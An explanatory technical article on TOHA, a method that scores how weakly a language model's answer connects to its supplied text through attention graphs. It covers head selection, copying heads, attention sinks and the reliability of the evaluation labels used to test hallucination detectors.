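# Topological divergence of attention graphs for detecting hallucinated answers in language models

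## Hallucinated answers, attention maps and the detectors in use

Topological divergence on attention graphs is a score for detecting hallucinations when a large language model answers from a supplied text, such as a company document or a news article. As the model writes, numbers called attention weights set how much each word draws on each earlier word. The score treats these weights as a graph and measures how weakly the answer is connected to the supplied text. A weakly connected answer is more likely to contain things the text does not support. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev et al., 2025) introduces TOHA, the main detector of this kind. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov et al., 2026) applies the same measure to generated code.

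### Unsupported is not the same as false

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to make a model answer from documents. The system searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and puts them in the prompt with the question. The model then writes its response.

Suppose someone asks a town library's assistant when the building closes on Saturday, and the search returns a notice: "Open 9 to 6 on weekdays, 10 to 2 on Saturdays." The response "It closes at 2" is grounded, because the notice supports it. "It closes at 4" contradicts the notice. "It closes at 2, and parking is free" adds a claim that is not in the notice. For a RAG system, the last two responses are hallucinations because they include content that the supplied text does not support.

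The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something the source doesn't support. It also adopts a broader distinction between factuality, which is agreement with the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with the input. An answer can have either one without the other. The unsupported claim that parking at the library is free may be true. In the survey's example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may be accurate but appears nowhere in the source. If the library's notice is out of date, the answer "It closes at 2" is false even though it is faithful to the notice.

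TOHA targets faithfulness. It compares the response with the prompt and does not check whether the document itself is correct. A flag from TOHA is a reason to reread the document, but on its own it is weak evidence that the statement is untrue.

Voronkova and colleagues use "hallucinated" differently in the work on code. They count a program as hallucinated when it fails its functional tests, meaning it returns the wrong output for some input. A program can follow the task description closely and still contain a bug, so the link between loose attachment to the prompt and hallucination is less direct for code than for text.

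### Attention maps

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It receives prompt tokens and generates response tokens. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, represents every token by a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step that updates a token's vector with information from other tokens.

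The unit that performs this step is an attention head. Stack the vectors of all $n$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$. The head multiplies $X$ by two learned matrices to get queries, $Q = XW_Q$, and keys, $K = XW_K$, and then computes

$$W = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Each entry of $QK^T$ scores how well the query of one token matches the key of another. Softmax then works on one row at a time: it replaces every score $s$ by $e^s$ and divides by the total for the row. The results are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

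The matrix $W$ is the head's attention map, and its entry $w_{ij}$ is the attention weight of token $i$ on token $j$. The head's contribution to token $i$ is an average of a third set of vectors, the values $V = XW_V$, weighted by row $i$ of $W$.

TOHA and CodeTD both analyze decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every entry above the attention map's diagonal is zero. The first row contains a single 1 because the first token can attend only to itself. A response token's row covers the whole prompt, the response so far and the token itself. Each row sums to 1, so more weight on one token means less on the others.

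Every layer contains many heads, each with its own learned matrices. Llama-2-7B, one of the models in the TOHA experiments, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a single response produces 1,024 maps. The maps differ a great deal. In the older model BERT, Clark and colleagues (2019) found heads in which prepositions attend to their objects and others in which nearly every token attends to its neighbour. A signal about hallucination may well be present in only a few heads.

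Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Gu and colleagues, in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), credit the observation to Xiao and colleagues (2023) and write it as $A_{i,1} \gg \max_{j \neq 1} A_{i,j}$, meaning that token $i$'s weight on the first token far exceeds its weight on any other. Left-to-right reading explains part of the pattern. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can draw on the first, which takes in nothing from the others and is therefore a stable anchor. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that the sink keeps the model from mixing the tokens' information too much. That explanation is not settled, and *BOS Summary* (2026) lists several accounts of the sink, including a recent argument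 that it carries structured information.

The first token belongs to the prompt but usually carries none of the supplied text, since it is often just a marker for the start of the sequence. A response token that puts most of its attention there still counts as close to the prompt in the graph. Bazarova and colleagues report that, on the heads TOHA selects, strong attention to the first token is frequent in hallucinated responses and weaker in grounded ones. This is hard to reconcile with a score that treats attachment to the prompt as a sign of support, unless grounded responses put even more weight on particular words of the supplied text.

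### The detectors already in use

Researchers had several ways to flag hallucinated responses before anyone tried topology.

Uncertainty-based detectors use the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) give the example that a model can assign "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a", but its probabilities after "John Smith is a" are likely to be flat, so the word it generates may be wrong. Perplexity, $2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log_2 p_i}$, summarises the probabilities of the tokens actually written and equals 1 when the model gave each of them probability 1. Entropy, $-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$, measures how widely the probability at one position spreads over the vocabulary, and a detector can take its average or maximum over the response. Both measures take little compute, but they fail when the model gives a wrong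 answer high probability.

Sampling-based detectors ask the model the same question several times and compare the responses. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence by how poorly the other responses agree with it; Manakul and colleagues drew 20 of them. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups the responses by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, so that two wordings of one answer do not count as disagreement. *INSIDE* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes EigenScore, which takes an internal vector for each response and measures how widely these vectors scatter, using the log-determinant of their covariance matrix. All of these methods require several generations per question. They also cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, so Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to "confabulations",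 answers that are both arbitrary and incorrect.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and predicts whether a response is hallucinated. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an early one, a small neural network that uses a language model's hidden vectors to predict whether a sentence is true. Probes need only one pass through the model but many labelled examples, and Bazarova and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that they transfer poorly between tasks. TOHA also needs labelled responses to choose its attention heads, but only 50 to 100 of them.

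Attention-based detectors, which include the topological ones, work from attention maps. LLM-Check (2024) uses, among other things, the weight that tokens put on themselves. Lookback Lens (2024) trains a classifier on the ratio between attention to the supplied context and attention to the text generated so far. LapEigvals (2025) treats the map as a graph, as the topological detectors do, but feeds a classifier the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes it. The topological detectors assume that connectivity helps reveal hallucinations, because a response token can be linked to the prompt through other response tokens, and summing its weights on the prompt misses such a path.

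### How to read a ROC AUC

Nearly all comparisons between these detectors use one number, the ROC AUC. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated response higher than a randomly chosen grounded one.

Suppose two hallucinated responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and three grounded ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each hallucinated response with each grounded one gives six pairs. The hallucinated response scores higher in five of them, so the ROC AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

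A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank grounded responses above hallucinated ones. Voronkova and colleagues multiply the same number by 100.

ROC AUC needs no cut-off, so it can be used to compare scores on different scales. But anyone who deploys a detector has to choose a score above which to raise an alarm, and ROC AUC does not show which score to choose. A ROC AUC of 0.83 also does not mean that 83 per cent of the alarms will be right. If hallucinations are rare, most alarms can be false even with a good ROC AUC.

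### From machine-written text to hallucinated answers

Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) applied topology to attention maps in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, and knew of no earlier attempt. Turning an attention map into an ordinary graph requires a threshold for which weights count as edges, and a small change in that threshold can alter the graph's whole structure. Topological data analysis, a set of mathematical tools for describing the shape of data, avoids choosing a single threshold by going through all of them in turn. As the threshold rises and weak edges drop out, the graph splits into separate pieces, called connected components, and its loops break. A barcode records the thresholds at which each piece or loop appears and disappears. In the paper's illustration, one of BERT's maps for the sentence "I love you" starts as a single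 piece with two loops and ends as five isolated tokens, including the two special markers that BERT adds.

Kushnareva and colleagues trained a linear classifier on such features to distinguish human writing from text generated by GPT-2 and GROVER. Using counts of pieces, edges and loops, the classifier scored 86.9 on web text, compared with 88.7 for a fully trained BERT. On news articles, the classifier scored 63.0 and BERT scored 62.9.

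In *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022) used the same features to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable; "Maryann should leaving" is not. Topological features raised the scores of BERT-type classifiers in English, Italian and Swedish. The largest gain was 0.24, in Italian, on a correlation scale with a maximum of 1. TOHA also defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight, as that paper did, and uses the length of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that joins all the tokens, as a feature of the graph.

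Cherniavskii and colleagues could also compare two sentences, but only by matching their tokens one to one, which isn't possible for a prompt and its response. TOHA instead adapts a divergence from *Manifold Topology Divergence* (Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues, 2021), which evaluates image generators by comparing a cloud of real examples with a cloud of generated ones. The two clouds can differ in size. In tests on images, 3D shapes and stock-market series, the divergence detected generators that missed part of the real data or produced examples outside it. The original version counts loops, but TOHA keeps only the connected components, so its divergence is the length of the shortest set of edges that attaches every response token to the prompt.

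The TOHA paper first appeared in April 2025, and Bazarova and colleagues published it at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in July 2026. Skoltech (2026), the Moscow institute that developed the method with Sberbank, reports that TOHA is already part of SIRIN, Sberbank's open-source library for detecting hallucinations. CodeTD followed in September 2026. It applies a trained classifier to every attention head, whereas TOHA averages over a few. *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (2026) continues the work on grammar. It uses only connected components and compares them with sentence length and simple attention statistics to test whether topology adds anything to features that take less computation.

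Serguei Barannikov is an author of both detector papers and all three earlier papers from 2021 and 2022. The main evidence for both detectors therefore comes from the overlapping groups of researchers who built them.

Bazarova and colleagues compared TOHA with eight earlier detectors. Seven date from 2023 and 2024: perplexity and maximum entropy in the versions they used, SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy, EigenScore, LLM-Check and HaloScope, which learns from unlabelled responses. The eighth, ReDeEP, dates from 2025 and is based on how a model uses retrieved text. Some of these methods are still standard points of comparison, and *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of hallucination detectors from June 2026, includes EigenScore. But a lead over these eight does not show how TOHA would compare with detectors published since.

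## Choosing the attention heads that carry the signal

TOHA can compute a score for every attention head in a model, or 1,024 scores per response for Llama-2-7B, but it uses at most ten of them. The choice of heads is the only part of the method that depends on labelled data.

### From a thousand scores to one

Take a response with tokens $R$ and a prompt with tokens $P$. For head $j$ in layer $i$, the score is

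$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{|R|}\,\text{MTop-Div}(R, P)$$

where $|R|$ is the number of response tokens. MTop-Div, short for Manifold Topology Divergence, is the length of the minimum spanning forest. This is the shortest set of edges that attaches every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. The prompt tokens count as already joined to one another, so they need no edges of their own. The forest has exactly one edge per response token, so $d_{ij}$ is the average length of an edge. Because an edge's length is 1 minus an attention weight, a score of 0.3 means that the links holding the response to the prompt have an average weight of 0.7. The division stops a long response from scoring high merely because it has more tokens.

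To choose heads, TOHA needs a calibration set: a small collection of responses that people or another model have already labelled as hallucinated or grounded. For each head, it subtracts the average score of the grounded responses, $\bar{d}_{ij}^{\,\text{grounded}}$, from the average score of the hallucinated ones, $\bar{d}_{ij}^{\,\text{halluc}}$:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \bar{d}_{ij}^{\,\text{halluc}} - \bar{d}_{ij}^{\,\text{grounded}}$$

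TOHA then ranks the heads from the largest difference to the smallest. It starts with the top head and adds the others one at a time in ranked order, up to ten heads. At each step it averages the scores of the heads in the set and computes the ROC AUC of that average on the same calibration responses. It keeps the set with the highest ROC AUC. To judge a new response, it averages the scores of the heads in that set.

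Here is the procedure on invented scores for three heads, three hallucinated responses (H1 to H3) and three grounded ones (G1 to G3):

| Head | H1 | H2 | H3 | G1 | G2 | G3 | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Head A alone correctly orders eight of the nine hallucinated–grounded pairs, which gives a ROC AUC of 0.89. Its one error is ranking G2 above H2. Averaging A with B corrects this error and raises the ROC AUC to 1. Adding C lowers it back to 0.89 because C gives H1 a very low score. TOHA would therefore keep A and B.

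The ranking ignores how much a head's scores vary within each class, so a noisy head can rank above a steadier one that separates the classes better. The ROC AUC check only partly corrects this, because it can shorten the list but can't reorder it. The ranking also puts heads with a large negative difference at the bottom, even though a head that consistently scores hallucinated responses lower would be just as informative with its sign reversed.

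In the April 2025 version of *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues (2025) used at most six heads to save computation. They chose the number of heads on a separate validation set, and took all the labels from the training part of RAGTruth, a collection of model responses that human annotators checked against supplied documents. The published version allows up to ten heads and uses one calibration set both to rank the heads and to choose how many to use. This requires fewer labels, but the ROC AUC on the calibration set is optimistic because the same responses were used to rank the heads. Scores on separate test responses don't have this bias.

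### What "training-free" means here

Bazarova and colleagues call TOHA training-free, and in the April version they list it among the unsupervised methods. According to Skoltech, the method trains no additional model but uses a small amount of annotated data for configuration. "Training-free" is accurate if training means fitting weights. "Unsupervised" is harder to defend, because TOHA needs 50 to 100 hallucination labels, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy need none.

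Still, TOHA learns much less from its labels than a trained classifier does. A linear classifier on the scores of all 1,024 heads would fit 1,024 weights and a constant. TOHA uses the labels only to rank the heads and choose how many to keep, from one to ten, and it gives every kept head equal weight. This leaves less room to overfit the calibration set.

Some room remains, because the top head is the best of a thousand. Suppose that a head's scores vary within each class with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 25 hallucinated and 25 grounded responses, the difference of averages has a standard error of

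$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{25} + \tfrac{1}{25}} \approx 0.014$$

If none of the 1,024 heads carried any signal and their errors were independent, the largest difference among them would still be about 0.045 by chance. Doubling the calibration set to 100 lowers that to about 0.03.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the real differences. In the April version's heat maps, the largest differences are between 0.2 and 0.3 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. On RAGTruth, they are about 0.06 for Mistral-7B on questions and about 0.01 for Llama-2-7B on summaries. If the assumed spread is roughly right, 50 labels would be plenty for differences as large as those on CoQA but far too few to find the best head for Llama-2-7B on summaries, because chance differences would be much larger than the real one.

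Bazarova and colleagues also varied the number of heads and found that one already works well, which is consistent with the signal being concentrated in a few heads. The exact number TOHA uses therefore matters less than whether the top-ranked head is a good one. With 25 responses of each class, a ROC AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.07. Comparisons between different numbers of heads are less noisy because they use the same responses, but a small gain from adding a fourth or fifth head is still weak evidence that the extra head helps.

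Labelled responses from the intended use would also help a user choose the cut-off for raising an alarm.

### The same few heads on different datasets

A short calibration is useful only if the chosen heads also work on other data, and Bazarova and colleagues report that they do. In the published version of their paper, four heads in Mistral-7B and three in Llama-2-7B, which they call hallucination-aware heads, separate hallucinated from grounded responses on three datasets.

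In the April version, Bazarova and colleagues marked each model's four heads with the largest differences on each of RAGTruth questions, RAGTruth summaries and CoQA. Two heads in each model were among the top four on all three: head 3 of layer 19 and head 19 of layer 8 in Mistral-7B, and head 16 of layer 12 and head 26 of layer 9 in Llama-2-7B. If the three rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one head appearing in all of them would be about 6 in 100,000.

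That figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because some heads are more likely than others to rank highly. A head whose scores vary a lot will show large differences on many datasets, and some of those differences will be accidental. A head that gives nearly every response the same score can't reach the top of any ranking. Some heads would therefore recur across the rankings even if their scores had no link to hallucination.

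A comparison with other measures helps here. Bazarova and colleagues also chose heads on MS MARCO, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, using three alternatives to the topological score:

- entropy, which is high when attention spreads over many tokens
- spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector
- Wasserstein distance, the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into another.

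The heads chosen this way did not carry over to CoQA. So selecting heads by some statistic of the attention map is not enough to make the choice stable, and the divergence seems to capture something more consistent.

This doesn't establish that the topology makes the difference. The divergence measures links from the response back to the prompt, while entropy and spectral norm describe the attention map in general. A closer control would take each response token's largest attention weight on any earlier token and average these weights over the response. In a decoder-only model, attaching each response token by its strongest backward link already produces a valid forest. The minimum forest can be shorter only because a weakly linked token may also attach through a later token that attends to it. If the average chose the same heads, the strength of individual links would explain most of the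 difference.

### Copying heads

What do the hallucination-aware heads do in the model? Bazarova and colleagues found that they overlap with heads that copy text from the prompt.

The basic copying unit in a transformer is the induction head. Suppose a text contains "lamp seven fork green" and later ends with "lamp seven fork". At the second "fork", an induction head attends to "green", the token that followed the first "fork", and raises the probability that the model writes "green" next. It does this even for random words like these, whose meaning doesn't help predict the next word.

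Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, measure how much each head contributes to this. They build a prompt from a random sequence of tokens that appears twice, and stop the second copy just before a token that the model could copy from the first. Then they make a corrupted prompt by replacing the whole first copy with different random tokens, which leaves nothing useful to copy. They run the model on both prompts, take one head's output at the last token of the intact prompt, and insert it at the same position in the corrupted run. The head's token-copying score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct next token, averaged over many sequences:

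$$C_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left( p_k^{\text{restored}} - p_k^{\text{corrupted}} \right)$$

Here $C_h$ is the score of head $h$, $N$ is the number of sequences, and $p_k$ is the probability of the correct next token in sequence $k$, measured with and without the inserted output. Because the experiment changes only one head's output, a high score shows that the head can cause copying, which a correlation between attention and copying would not show.

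TOHA uses only attention weights, not the heads' outputs, so it also matters where these heads attend. In Llama-2-7B, Feucht and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between the token-copying score and attention to the token about to be copied. The relationship is clear but loose, and some heads attend to the right token but do little of the copying.

Feucht and colleagues also found a separate kind of head that copies whole words or names. They identified these heads by giving the model a word made of several tokens and measuring each head's effect on the word's second token. These word-level copiers tend to attend to the end of the word and sit mostly in the early-middle layers, while token copiers are more scattered and more common late in the model. Disabling word-level copiers damaged the model's ability to translate and produce synonyms. Both abilities stayed mostly intact when token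 copiers were disabled, but the model could no longer repeat nonsense. When 32 token copiers were disabled in Llama-2-7B, the model paraphrased a sentence it had been asked to copy verbatim.

Bazarova and colleagues compared the hallucination-aware heads with each model's 25 strongest copying heads and found an overlap. Those 25 are about 2.4 per cent of the heads in either model, so four heads drawn at random would include at least one of them only about 9 per cent of the time. Some connection with copying is therefore likely.

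The connection suggests a simple explanation for why TOHA works. When a response repeats something in the document, a copying head links it to the passage with a strong attention weight, which makes the edge short. That strong link is missing when the model writes something the document doesn't contain, because the head has nothing to copy.

It also suggests where TOHA should fail. The library notice from earlier reads "Open 9 to 6 on weekdays, 10 to 2 on Saturdays." Suppose the assistant answers "Open 9 to 6 on Saturdays." Every word is in the notice, mostly in the same order, so the copying links could be strong even though the answer is wrong. The answer "Saturday hours end in the early afternoon" is grounded but repeats few of the notice's words, so token-copying heads might leave it loosely attached. A detector built on these heads may partly measure how closely a response follows the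 document's wording.

### Choosing heads without labels

If copying explains the signal, then heads chosen for copying alone should detect hallucinations. Bazarova and colleagues tested this with a variant of TOHA that averages the divergence over the model's top four copying heads. It needs no hallucination labels, only copying scores, which depend on the model and can be reused for every dataset. Its ROC AUC was:

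| Model | CoQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.66 |

This is better evidence for the copying account than the overlap is. The selection used no information about hallucination, so a lucky choice of calibration set can't explain the heads' performance. The results are good on CoQA but modest on MS MARCO, where those for Llama-2-7B are not much better than guessing.

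In the April version of the paper, which used labels to choose heads on RAGTruth questions, TOHA scored 0.858 on CoQA for Llama-2-7B and 0.867 for Mistral-7B. The label-free variant scores slightly higher for Llama-2-7B and about 0.1 lower for Mistral-7B. The comparison is rough because the experiments come from different versions of the paper, but it suggests that copying heads are a reasonable starting point when no labelled responses are available. It also suggests that for some models, the heads that detect hallucinations best aren't the ones that copy best.

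### The puzzle of the first token

Hallucinated responses often show strong attention to the prompt's first token, the start marker. By itself, this should make them look grounded, because a strong weight on a prompt token gives a short edge. Bazarova and colleagues saw many response tokens attached to the start marker in the forests. They read this as an intuitive sign of hallucination, since the head is attending to a token without content instead of meaningful parts of the document.

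The definition of the score doesn't remove the problem, because $P$ contains the prompt tokens and the paper mentions no exception for the first one. The contradiction would disappear if the code behind the published results left the start marker out of the graph, since a token that gives most of its attention to the marker would have little left for other tokens and would get a long edge. Under the definition as written, the explanation has to come from the other links.

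Let $a$ be a response token's weight on the marker and $b$ its largest weight on any other earlier token. Together they can't exceed 1. Leaving aside attachments through later tokens, its edge has length

$$1 - \max(a, b)$$

Suppose that a token in a grounded response has $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.75$ because the head is copying from the document, so its edge has length 0.25. A token in a hallucinated response might have $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, and an edge of length 0.5. The hallucinated token attends more to the start marker but is still further from the prompt. Both observations are true provided that copying links in grounded responses are stronger than links to the marker in hallucinated ones.

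That condition can fail. If the hallucinated token had $a = 0.9$, its edge would shrink to 0.1 and the token would look better supported than the copied one. Some heads may well behave like this, since attention sinks can absorb most of a token's attention. Such a head would tend to have a negative $\Delta$, and TOHA's ranking would place it near the bottom. The April heat maps contain heads with negative differences, as low as about −0.1 on CoQA. Head selection may therefore keep the first token from distorting the score.

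The April version describes another pattern that could help. In some hallucinated responses, many tokens attach to seemingly random places in the prompt, which Bazarova and colleagues call "entanglement". They attribute it to attention spreading evenly over the text, which makes every weight small and even the shortest available edge long. A hallucinated response could contain both these tokens and tokens that attach to the start marker. If four of its ten tokens had edges of length 0.3 to the start marker and the other six had edges of length 0.9, the average would be 0.66, well above that of a response full of copied phrases.

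Strong copying links seem the most likely explanation, because they fit the overlap with copying heads and the label-free results. Recomputing the scores without the start marker would test this explanation directly. Another option is Feucht and colleagues' weighting, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the attended token's value vector and rescales the row to sum to 1. They use it because attention often "rests" on unimportant tokens such as the start marker, which the weighting tends to correct for. If TOHA separated the two classes better after either change, attention to the first token would have been hiding part of the signal.

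## The test answers, their labels and their length

If copying explains TOHA's signal, the detector should do worse on wrong answers that reuse the document's words and on correct answers that paraphrase it. How often such answers appeared in the tests depends on which responses the researchers collected and how they labelled them.

### Six datasets, five models

Bazarova and colleagues tested TOHA on responses from five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. All five date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards.

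Two of the six datasets are parts of RAGTruth, which contains 18,000 annotated responses in total, according to *LettuceDetect* (2025). One part has questions from MS MARCO, each with up to three passages. The other has summaries of news articles, some from the CNN/Daily Mail collection (CNN/DM) and some more recent. The remaining four datasets are CoQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and XSum (one-sentence summaries of news articles). RAGTruth has no responses from Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, so its results cover three models. The HotpotQA results cover two.

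Each run used a quarter of the responses as the test set, and the reported scores are averages over five runs. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 5,767 responses by six models in the question part of RAGTruth, or about 960 per model, which leaves about 240 for testing. If half of them are hallucinated, a ROC AUC near 0.67 has a standard error of roughly 0.035. For Qwen2.5-7B on CoQA, with fewer than 100 test responses, the standard error is closer to 0.05. Averaging five runs reduces this error somewhat, but less than five independent samples would, because all the runs draw on the same responses. A lead of 0.02 or 0.03 on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

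### RAGTruth's human labels

Human annotators marked the unsupported words in each RAGTruth response. The marked text either conflicts with the source or makes a claim that has no basis in it, and both kinds of error can be evident or subtle. Bazarova and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if any of its words are marked.

Some of these errors should be hard for a copying-based detector to find. In an example from *LettuceDetect*, the source has "lowest 75% or highest 25%" and the response has "highest 75%", so every word of the error is in the source.

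Annotators also miss errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels with a refined set and finds that they differ on 1,546 responses. In 676 of these, the original annotators marked no hallucinations, but the refined labels include at least one. One source reported that an illness affected 95 passengers and 5 crew, 100 people in total, but the response said "100 passengers and 5 crew". Under the original labels, flagging such an error would count as a false positive.

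A detector can also score well on the pooled RAGTruth dataset by recognising which task a response comes from, because models hallucinate far more often on its third task, turning structured data into text, than on the other two. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives hallucination rates for Llama-2-7B of 86 per cent on this task, 52 per cent on questions and 46 per cent on summaries. The paper's "naïve classifier", which flags every response to the data task and nothing else, had a ROC AUC of 0.71 on the pooled dataset, close to the 0.73 to 0.75 reported for ReDeEP, one of the detectors TOHA is compared with. On questions alone, ReDeEP scored 0.64. Bazarova and colleagues leave out the data task and report questions and summaries separately, so TOHA can't gain from recognising the task.

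### Labelling by word overlap and GPT-4o

For CoQA, SQuAD and XSum, Bazarova and colleagues generated the responses themselves and labelled them automatically. CoQA and SQuAD come with reference answers, so the first step measures how closely a response matches the reference with Rouge-L. This score takes the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the response $r$ and the reference $a$, then

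$$\text{Rouge-L} = \frac{2\ell}{r + a}$$

where $r$ and $a$ are the numbers of words in each. A response with a score of 1 matches the reference exactly and counts as grounded. A response becomes a candidate hallucination if its score is at most 0.3 and it doesn't contain any reference answer as a substring. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then reviews the candidates, and only those it confirms count as hallucinated.

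Suppose the question is about the library's Saturday hours and the reference answer is "10 to 2":

| Response | Rouge-L | Correct? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10 to 2" | 1 | yes | grounded |
| "The library is open from 10 to 2 on Saturdays" | 0.46 | yes | none |
| "From ten until two" | 0 | yes | none, if GPT-4o sees that it is correct |
| "It is open 10 to 4" | 0.44 | no | none |
| "All day until midnight" | 0 | no | hallucinated, if GPT-4o confirms |

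The test set keeps the first and last responses, which are the easiest to tell apart. It leaves out the correct paraphrase and the wrong answer that is mostly copied, which should be the two hardest cases for TOHA. The grounded answers all repeat the reference word for word, and in SQuAD the reference is a piece of the passage. Selecting data this way favors a detector that measures copying.

The scores are consistent with this concern. TOHA's ROC AUC for Llama-2-13B is 0.92 on CoQA and 0.88 on SQuAD, while on the two parts of RAGTruth it ranges from 0.56 to 0.76 across the three models. On XSum, where Bazarova and colleagues skipped the overlap filter and relied on GPT-4o alone, Llama-2-13B scores 0.66. But the datasets also differ in task and response length, so these scores don't show how much the filter contributes. Scoring TOHA on the same CoQA responses with and without the middle cases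 would measure the filter's effect.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence to the contrary. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, was built from questions on which one model's answer had a Rouge score below 0.1. The researchers worried that this would select easy hallucinations, but detectors' ROC AUC differed by at most 0.05 between levels of overlap. However, they used overlap only to choose questions, and people did all the labelling, so grounded and hallucinated responses passed through the same filter, whereas in CoQA and SQuAD the two classes come from opposite ends of the overlap scale.

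*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the cruder practice of labelling every response that scores below 0.3 a hallucination. With these labels, perplexity had a ROC AUC of 0.85 on Mistral's answers to a set of Google search questions, compared with 0.58 when a language model judged the answers. The same change lowered EigenScore's ROC AUC from 0.80 to 0.65 on SQuAD questions asked without their passages. GPT-4o's review reduces this mislabelling in TOHA's evaluation because it can reject a candidate that is correct but worded differently, but it doesn't restore responses that the filter has already dropped.

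### How reliable GPT-4o's labels are

To check GPT-4o's labels, three members of the team each labelled about 100 responses per dataset. Each pair agreed on 81 per cent of the responses on average. Because the labels were yes-or-no, two of the three still agreed whenever the vote split, so all three agreed on about 71 per cent. Bazarova and colleagues used only these unanimous cases as the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy on them, averaged over five versions of its instructions, was 0.81 for CoQA and 0.85 for SQuAD. It would probably be lower on the disputed cases.

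Accuracy on CoQA ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the prompt. This is a wide range for a change of wording, though Bazarova and colleagues describe the results as consistent across prompts.

These figures are for GPT-4o alone, so they probably overstate the error in the CoQA and SQuAD labels. An exact match is rarely wrong, and an answer is labelled hallucinated only if it has low overlap and GPT-4o confirms the label. The error matters more on XSum, where GPT-4o is the only judge and the paper gives no accuracy for it.

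What would such errors do to a detector's score? Let $\alpha$ be the share of responses labelled hallucinated that are really grounded, and $\beta$ the share labelled grounded that are really hallucinated. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, a true ROC AUC of $A$ appears as

$$A' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 15 per cent of the answers under each label are wrongly labelled, a detector with a true ROC AUC of 0.80 would have a measured ROC AUC of 0.71. TOHA's true ROC AUC on XSum may therefore be somewhat higher than the reported one.

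Label errors can raise a detector's measured performance when they are related to its scores. Chen and colleagues tested a language-model judge, prompted with a few examples, against two sets of labels. Its F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of hallucinations caught, was 0.69 on human labels and 0.93 on labels from another language-model judge. Flipping labels at random lowered its F1 to 0.61. TOHA doesn't ask a language model for a verdict, so it is less likely to share GPT-4o's mistakes. But its scores may favor copied words, as the labels do because of the overlap filter. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that when the same factor biases both the labels and the detectors, it skews the ranking of detectors by ROC AUC. Their experiments concern length, but the argument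 should hold for copying too.

Bazarova and colleagues tried to balance the two classes while keeping the labels clean, so the number of responses varies by model. The table gives the total for each set, with the percentage labelled hallucinated in brackets:

| Model | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,552 (50%) | 700 (44%) | 749 (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 750 (50%) | 698 (63%) | 746 (32%) |
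| Llama-2-13B | 663 (42%) | 750 (42%) | 730 (28%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 706 (50%) | 750 (47%) | 650 (37%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 389 (44%) | 846 (50%) | 750 (26%) |

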